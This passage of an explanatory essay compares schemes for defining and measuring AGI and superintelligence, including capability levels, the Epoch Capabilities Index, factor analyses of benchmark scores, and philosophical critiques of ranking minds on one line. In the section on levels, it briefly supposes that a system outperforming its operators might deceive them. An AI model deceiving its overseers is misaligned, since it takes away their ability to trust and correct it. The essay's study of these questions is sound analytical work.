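To reach AAI-5, a system must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. It must also keep improving itself and keep finding and installing useful new tools. Chojecki measures improvement as the gain in a system's overall score per unit of resources that the system itself uses. This rate must hold steady or rise in at least 80% of task families and fall only slightly in the rest.

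These conditions require both a level of ability and continuing self-improvement. A machine that was vastly better than humanity at everything but had stopped improving, perhaps because it was close to the limits of physics, would not qualify. Every level from AAI-2 upwards requires self-improvement, so a superhuman machine that could not revise itself would rank no higher than AAI-1, alongside early language-model agents. Its overall score would be zero, because Chojecki combines the axes with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, and its self-improvement score would be zero.

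The test against experts also measures how certain a lead is, and reveals little about its size. Chojecki divides the lead by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and suggests 2 as the pass mark. Suppose a machine averages 0.81, the experts average 0.80, and the gap between them typically varies by 0.1 from task to task. With 25 tasks, the result is 0.5 and the machine fails, but with 400 tasks the same lead gives 2 and it passes.

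Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in a finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that wherever the system's lead over the experts is too small, the lead grows at some minimum rate until it is large enough. This is much of what a sceptic would dispute, so the proof mainly shows what one must assume to expect the result.

### Organisations as the standard

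OpenAI had shared a five-stage scale internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). It runs from chatbots that hold conversations, through reasoners that solve problems at human level, agents that take actions, and innovators that help with invention, to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Quartz reported that a reasoner matches a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools, and that an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days.

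These stages describe kinds of work more than amounts of ability. A system could help to invent things (the fourth stage) without being able to act alone for several days (part of the third). "The work of an organisation" is also a loose standard, since a corner shop and a space agency are both organisations. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the list, given that OpenAI exists to build it. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence isn't named among the stages either.

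Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is Competent AGI in the earlier DeepMind scheme. A superintelligence, by their standard, would outperform whole organisations. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that would mean surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

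The 2010 cut-off keeps the human side of the comparison fixed. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, and without a cut-off they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on *human obsolescence*, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. A chess program would meet this standard for chess if a grandmaster's advice won it no extra games. They rejected the definition for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people working with a powerful AI may still contribute something long after the AI has overtaken organisations that work without it. They also thought the definition could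 be misunderstood, because humans would be far from obsolete even if they could add nothing to the thinking. Somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

The rejected definition is easier to test, because researchers could run the system on a particular task with and without human help. Testing the chosen bar would mean isolating tens of thousands of experts for a decade with 2010 computers, which nobody is going to do. Genewein and colleagues present their bar as an aid to the imagination. They argue that AGI and superintelligence need to be clearly far apart on a continuum, but that neither needs a precise threshold.

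### One machine, several labels

The schemes disagree most about machines just above the best humans. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. It notes that no human has this kind of intelligence, which is closer to that of many top experts combined. It applies "superintelligence" only to a system that outperforms collective human expertise. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the term AGI further up the scale, using "Superhuman AGI" for the middle of three levels, between Embryonic and Ultimate AGI.

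Imagine a machine that is slightly better than the best individual at every cognitive task but no match for a large organisation.

| Scheme | Where superintelligence begins | Label for this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Above every individual human | Superintelligence |
| Chalmers | As far above the best human as that human is above a mouse | AI+, short of superintelligence |
| Keep the Future Human | Above collective human expertise | Full AGI |
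| Genewein and colleagues | Above tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Far above humans, but off the scale | AGI, with a score of 100% |
| Chojecki | Above expert teams and still improving itself | AAI-1 if it can't improve itself |

Shane Legg co-wrote both DeepMind papers, yet the bar for superintelligence rose from the best individual in the first to a large organisation in the second. Two forecasters using different bars could therefore agree about every future machine and still date superintelligence years apart.

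### The case for levels

Levels can at least show when people who seem to disagree about whether AGI has arrived are only using the word differently. Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and found that several belong at different points on their grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could do so many things, a standard that corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI.

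Levels also make progress visible before anyone reaches the end of the scale. A test whose only possible results were "AGI" and "not AGI" would not show the rise from 27% to 57% between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The profile also shows that the newer model gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing memories.

The most important practical argument is that developers and governments can match safeguards to ability. Morris and colleagues expect most of the danger below Expert AGI to come from people, through misuse or accident. Expert AGI would probably disrupt the economy by displacing workers, although it might make systems less likely to carry out tasks incorrectly. They associate the most extreme risks with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, because a system that outperforms its operators at most things might also be able to deceive them.

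"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from tools a person fully controls to agents that act alone. A more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but nobody has to grant it. A developer could build an AGI and still use it only as a consultant that answers when asked. A system's level of ability alone therefore doesn't determine how dangerous it is, because the risk also depends on what people allow it to do.

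### The case against thresholds

Every threshold depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must do and what share it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because no person is good at everything either. The rating can also depend on the user. They rated DALL-E 2 Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write instructions that got the best out of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition of the AGI score also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

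An AGI score also depends on the method of averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the score with a geometric mean. For general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in culture. An ordinary average gives it 80 out of 100. The geometric mean gives about 6, and would give zero if the calculation didn't replace the zero in culture with a tiny positive number. GPT-5, which had half marks in culture, gets 90 by the first method and 87 by the second. If zeros were not replaced, a geometric mean of all ten abilities would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to zero, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

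The better method depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a simple total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to form new memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting the score in each area alongside the total.

Human baselines also change. If skilled adults start using AI at work, the 50th percentile of skilled adults rises, and a system could drop from Competent to Emerging without having changed. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison should be allowed tools. They suggest that the safety of a self-driving car may need to be compared with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver. Fixing the human baseline at 2010 avoids the problem but makes the comparison less useful over time. In 2040, a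 machine could outperform experts with thirty-year-old tools and still do worse than people using current ones.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a more political objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use it appear to share a goal but disagree about which abilities are worth having. Deciding which tasks count is partly a value judgement, and a scale can make it look purely technical. The judgement can also be commercial. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that does not measure reasoning or memory.

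Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding this trap by calling on people to examine the disagreements. People who publish a definition of a level at least have to write down their choices. The objection applies more strongly to people who use "AGI" or "superintelligence" without defining them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that policy should depend on three specific capabilities rather than on general levels of intelligence. These are sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research that needs no human involvement. A system with any of them could be a grave threat while still falling short of AGI. The paper considers general levels a poor guide because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the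 letter "r" in "strawberry", and a system might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes.

This objection is hard to answer when it comes to safeguards, because a model that can help engineer a virus calls for the same precautions whether or not it can remember last week's conversation. Morris and colleagues partly concede the point. They warn that a system that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and a single level doesn't show which ability came first.

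But specific capabilities need thresholds too. Someone still has to decide which virologists count as experts and how often a model must match them. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic combined the two approaches in a policy that assigns models to safety levels according to their dangerous capabilities. The objection undermines the use of one general level to decide on every safeguard, but general levels can still be useful for following overall progress.

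### Is "superintelligence" clearer than "AGI"?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss "AGI" as too vague but keep "superintelligence", which they define as AI vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. This seems inconsistent at first, because both terms compare a machine with humans across many tasks, and "vastly" is a vague word that definitions of AGI don't need. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same kind of disagreement behind both terms.

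Around human level, an uneven system passes some tests and fails others, so the verdict depends on which tests people choose. If a machine were far above people even at its weakest task, any reasonable choice of tests would give the same verdict. People could therefore agree that such a machine is superintelligent even if they disagree about exactly where the line falls.

The defence works for machines well past the threshold, but it doesn't help to identify the first superintelligence. A machine might be vastly better than people at 90% of tasks and slightly worse at the rest, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is "virtually all". If failing to fold clothes can disqualify a system from being an AGI, it should also count against a superintelligence, which has to excel at virtually all tasks. Elsewhere, the paper limits superintelligence to nearly all *cognitive* tasks, which removes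 this problem, but the same limit would remove it for AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, co-written later in 2025 by two of the paper's three authors, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, adopts that limit and leaves out physical skills.

Their position is more consistent as a policy than as an argument about words. They propose that rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They expect the third of the specific capabilities, fully autonomous AI research, to lead to superintelligence. Since the threat is of little use once a superintelligence exists, states would have to act on earlier signs such as this one. "Superintelligence" then names the outcome that states want to prevent a rival from reaching alone, and nobody needs to know exactly where it starts. "AGI" could be used just as loosely, as a name for a region of the scale. The vagueness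 becomes a serious problem only when a law, contract or forecast depends on exactly when a system crosses the line.

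## Can one number rank today's AI systems?

The schemes of levels all start with a decision about which people and which tasks to measure machines against. A statistical scale can postpone that decision. It takes AI models' existing scores on many benchmarks and gives each model the single number that best accounts for them. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Such a number ranks models from different years well, but it is less reliable for rival models released within a few months of each other. It also can't rank people and machines together, because some tests that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

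### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish AI systems only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Its later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a technique that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

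The method rests on one formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an exponent of zero and an expected score of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the model is 14 points ahead, e^(−1.4) is about 0.25 and the expected score is 1/1.25, or 80%. A lead of 28 points gives 94%, and a lead of 42 gives between 98% and 99%. Each additional 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about four, but this hardly changes a score that is already near 100%, so a benchmark with scores that high is poor at telling strong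 models apart.

Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply than WeirdML, but over a narrower range of ability.

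The formula can compare two models that never took the same test if a third model took both of their tests. Suppose that all slopes are 0.1. Model A scores 50% on an old test. Model B scores 80% on the old test and 50% on a new one. Model C scores 80% on the new test. B is then 14 points above A, and C is 14 points above B, so C is 28 points above A. The new test's difficulty can also be calculated from these scores, rather than set in advance, and is 14 points higher than the old test's.

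Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so a computer has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that minimized the formula's errors. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

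The choice of benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

### A scale with no zero and no top

The formula uses capability only in the difference C − D, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope α also leaves the scores unchanged, because the product α(C − D) stays the same. Infinitely many versions of the scale therefore fit the benchmark scores equally well. Epoch chose the version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

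This is why "twice as capable" has no meaning on the index. Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 174, which is 16% more than GPT-5's 150. Subtracting 126 from every capability and difficulty would change the scores to 48 and 24, and Claude Fable 5.2 would look twice as capable. Subtracting 149 would make it look 25 times as capable. All three versions of the index predict the same results on every benchmark.

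Temperature in degrees Celsius works the same way. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, but it makes sense to say that the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday. Epoch AI likewise treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. But that claim depends on the particular S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while keeping the models in the same order.

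Like the Elo ratings of chess players, the index also has no maximum, whereas the Legg-Hutter score has an upper bound and the AGI score stops at 100%. So no value of the index marks the limit of intelligence, and none marks the start of superintelligence unless someone adds human scores to the scale.

### The latest scores and the trend

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126.

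Progress sped up when companies began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models since then and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 onwards. The first line rises 14 points a year and the second rises 6. Although one model can't be twice as capable as another on this scale, progress can be more than twice as fast in one period as in another, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio between two rates. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a year at the new pace raises the best model's score from 50% to 80%.

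The newer line, extended to mid-November 2026, predicts about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. This one result could reflect a faster trend or an unusually good model.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a real acceleration, such as an intelligence explosion might produce. In simulations where the pace of progress suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. On average, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. Applied to the real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast.

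Linear growth on the index can correspond to exponential growth on another measure. The research organisation METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means that time horizons double about every four months and grow sevenfold in a year. We therefore can't tell from the shape of an ECI graph whether AI progress is explosive.

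Small gaps in the ranking mean little. In September 2026 Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so the intervals almost coincide. Scores can also shift when Epoch adds data, because it recalculates all the scores together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that aggregate scores in general contain substantial measurement noise, so it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a difference in ability.

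### How much does one dimension explain?

The index assumes that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues say this isn't strictly true and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. It works fairly well for benchmarks with plenty of data. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor explained this pattern. Researchers usually look for such a factor with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If that sum captures nearly all the variation, one number can stand in for all the scores.

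The share of variance that the first principal component captures depends mainly on how strongly the tests correlate. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Four unrelated tests give 25%, and four with correlations of 0.9 give 92.5%, so a share of 25% on four tests is no evidence of a general factor. In human test batteries the share is typically 40–60%.

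Four analyses have applied this method or a similar one to AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the index. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the possible scores exist, so his main calculation covers 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, uses a July 2026 snapshot of a commercial leaderboard, with the same model at different reasoning settings counted as separate entries. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, take their scores from the same leaderboard.

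| Analysis | Complete sample | Share of variation on the main dimension | Is there a second dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, gaps filled by estimates | About 50% | Borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | Not detected |
| Zhu | 96 entries, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | Not detected |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not detected |

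All four used *parallel analysis* to decide how many dimensions to keep. The method shuffles scores or generates random ones to see how large a component chance alone would produce, and keeps only components larger than that. In Zhu's data, the main component accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while chance would rarely give more than 1.79. The next accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 that chance could produce, so only one dimension was kept.

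Other rules give different answers. Zhu reviews earlier work in which researchers found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks, and eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. A second dimension is also less likely to appear in a small set of similar tests than in a varied one, which may partly explain why Epoch's share is so much lower than Krakauer's. Epoch's collection includes tests of video, computer use and games, whereas Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, coding and two kinds of mathematics.

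### Why successive releases inflate the correlations

Children's shoe sizes correlate strongly with their vocabularies if the sample runs from toddlers to teenagers, because both grow with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation would nearly vanish. Correlations between AI models' abilities have the same problem when the sample includes older and newer models, because later models are better at almost everything.

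| Released | Model | Coding score | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | B | 20 | 30 |
| 2025 | C | 50 | 40 |
| 2025 | D | 40 | 50 |
| 2026 | E | 70 | 60 |
| 2026 | F | 60 | 70 |

Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower science score, so the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.83, and a single dimension accounts for 91% of the variation. But that dimension doesn't help someone choose between E and F, because they have the same total score.

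Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch acknowledges that the range of models tested may partly explain these correlations. Some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer adds two causes of correlation that human testing mostly lacks: the models learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know.

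Researchers can correct for time by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. When Krakauer did this, the main dimension's share dropped from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Zhu made a similar correction to a slightly different measure, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common in a three-factor analysis. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 entries, the uncertainty range for the change ran from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

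A general factor therefore remains after the correction, so release dates do not fully explain it. But the corrected figure is not simply the true one, because, as Zhu notes, newer models really are better, and removing the effect of the date also removes that progress. The index captures the rise that models share, which is what a history of AI since 2019 should measure. A company choosing between two models released last month needs to know the differences that remain after that shared rise is removed.

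### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. He grouped the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each period, using one benchmark each for general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Main dimension's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
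| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On his reading, the share peaked while every laboratory was following the same approach of larger models and more data, then fell as they turned to different designs, such as reasoning models and models specialised for code. If he is right, any single scale of machine intelligence would describe AI less well as AI became more capable.

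The drop from 92% to 64% rests on too little data to establish that. The last period contains only four models, and Krakauer says that it allows no statistical test. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the main dimension would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, rests on somewhat more data and is slightly larger when he adds a science benchmark. Krakauer argues that time can't explain it, because the models within a period came out so close together. But the period with the peak lasted thirteen months and the next one only six, so the longer period probably contains more of the inflation that comes from successive releases. By 2024, scores on several of the tests were also close to the maximum. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't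 correlate across tests.

Krakauer also removed the main dimension from the scores and examined what was left. Models that did unexpectedly well on competition mathematics tended to do so on graduate-level science too, and the same was true of school mathematics and coding. Most of the other leftover correlations were negative, and the average across the five benchmarks was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one kind of ability at the expense of another.

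The average correlation is almost exactly what arithmetic alone would produce. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the main dimension, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one test has to be offset by negative ones on others. For five tests with equal leftover variation, this forces the average correlation to −1/4. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the two positive pairs may still reflect real groups of skills.

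### What the single number leaves out

A dimension too small to pass a statistical threshold can still help with prediction. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks closest to paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. This improvement is modest and appeared only with linear methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average predicted better. Even so, the result suggests that the leaderboard contains more than one kind of information, although the usual test finds only one dimension.

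Epoch's analysis of its own data suggests what that information might be. The borderline second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted on the image test.

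The same analysis offers two explanations of why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The analysis counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

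The difference matters for superintelligence. In a deep world, developers could raise the index by improving one ability, and skills nobody had trained would improve with it. In a contingent world, the index would keep rising only while companies kept paying for progress in every field, and a high score would not guarantee ability in a field they had neglected.

One way to find out is to give models tests that developers have not prepared them for. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three that psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a hidden rule that keeps changing. Across ten models, the average result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, which favours a deep general ability. The picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although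 it closely tracked another set of abstract visual puzzles among the six models with scores on both. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that visual reasoning is a good place to look for a second dimension.

Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and these can reverse the overall order. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

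A high score doesn't guarantee competence at whole jobs either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Four axes and nine kinds of human

The index has a more serious limit when it includes people as well as AI models. Its formula gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's slope or difficulty. But most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No pair of index values can put the person ahead on the puzzles and the model ahead on the science, so a single index has to treat at least one of the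 results as an error.

Researchers who wanted to put humans on the ECI scale first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This produced a tidy ranking, but only by removing tests on which people tend to win. In September 2026 they posted a version that keeps all the benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The weight of each ability varies by benchmark, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one if the benchmark draws on both. The formula also allows for guessing, so nobody's expected score on a test with four options falls below 25%.

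The test-takers include nine tiers of humans, from the average person to committees of experts in the relevant field. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each:

- **Fluid intelligence** covers abstract puzzles. The best models have probably passed the average person but remain behind experts. If the trend continues, they will reach the level of a domain expert by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028.
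- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** covers graduate-level science and hard mathematics. The best models are already above every human tier, with a probability of 85–95%.
- **Agentic capabilities** covers long tasks such as freelance projects and software engineering. The best models reached the level of a skilled generalist in about the summer of 2026, and on the current trend will pass committees of experts by mid-2027.
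- **Legacy question answering** covers older tests that most models had nearly exhausted by 2024. People appear to be ahead, but only because nobody has run these tests on the latest models.

On one test of chemistry knowledge, experts averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%, but the researchers say that the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Such tests reward recall across a whole field, whereas a chemist knows one part of it well and spends most of the day on work other than answering questions.

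Four axes predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than one axis did, but estimating four axes requires far more data. Only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the researchers ran the calculation without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of axes that explained the scores equally well.

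They added two assumptions to get a stable answer. The first was that more expert tiers of humans are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, so a committee can't be worse than one of its members. With only this assumption, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The second was that each new model in a family, such as Anthropic's Opus line, will probably improve on the one before, and by more if more time separates them. The data can override the second assumption, but where scores are scarce, part of the upward trend comes from the assumption.

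Even then, the ten runs produced the same axes but placed humans differently on them. The dates above come from six of the runs. In the other four, the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human tier on agentic capabilities. Both placements fit the scores equally well. Within the six runs, some of the 95% intervals around the dates extend to 2035. More human scores would narrow these intervals most, especially on the agentic axis, where the human tiers depend on a handful of measurements.

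## Is it a mistake to rank all minds on a single line?

Some philosophers think that better statistics won't produce a single index for people and machines, because intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise the *linear model*, on which all intelligent beings fall into a rough order from less intelligent to more. The sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence depends on such an order, and they propose to abandon it. Their argument makes a strong case against a single correct ranking of all minds. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which can be defined without a complete ranking, though only by setting a very strict standard.

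*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed five fallacies about progress in AI. One was to assume that the intelligence of a chess computer lies on the same continuum as a person's.

### The human standard and the missing weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to the marker in the middle of the scale, "human-level intelligence", because it shifts, is vague, and arguably has no principled basis. It shifts because people revise it whenever machines reach it, as they did after computers mastered chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses, so specialists can disagree about systems they can all inspect. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) noted that the philosophers Eddy Chen and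 David Danks, with two colleagues, think large language models already have human-level intelligence.

It isn't obvious why humans should be the measure of general intelligence. Apes presumably have it too, even though they do badly at human tasks such as spelling. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would rate poorly by a dolphin's standard of echolocation.

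None of these objections is enough on its own to rule out a single scale. A definition can keep the standard from shifting by fixing the comparison group in advance. Vagueness doesn't rule out an order either, since people can be ranked by height even though nobody knows exactly where "tall" begins. And people have reason to care about human tasks, because they depend on them and earn a living from them. A scale isn't misleading if it is openly described as measuring usefulness to humans.

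The argument about weights is more serious. Suppose someone listed every type of intellectual task, gave each a weight, scored a system on all of them and combined the results. One such model, Model X, might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, but deny that anyone can weight goals and environments non-arbitrarily. Legg and Hutter's own weights depend on the choice of reference machine. People can be ranked by height because a tape measure shows who is taller, but there is no comparable way to determine the weights.

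Ranking all minds on a single line might make sense if one underlying ability, a general factor, determined performance on everything. Most sensible ways of weighting different abilities would then give the same ranking. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks on his blog whether *g*, the psychologists' name for the general factor in people, might keep its meaning well beyond the highest human level. Analyses of benchmark scores do find a strong common dimension among AI models. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single real thing even in humans, and they point out that a correlation within one species need not hold outside it. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but that doesn't mean they have the other abilities that tend to accompany a high IQ in people.

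### Savants and strange intelligence

If machines can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, they may never pass through a stage at which they resemble people. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) calls today's chatbots *savant systems*, meaning systems that far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also invent facts and tend to agree with what the user believes. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savant systems and superintelligence.

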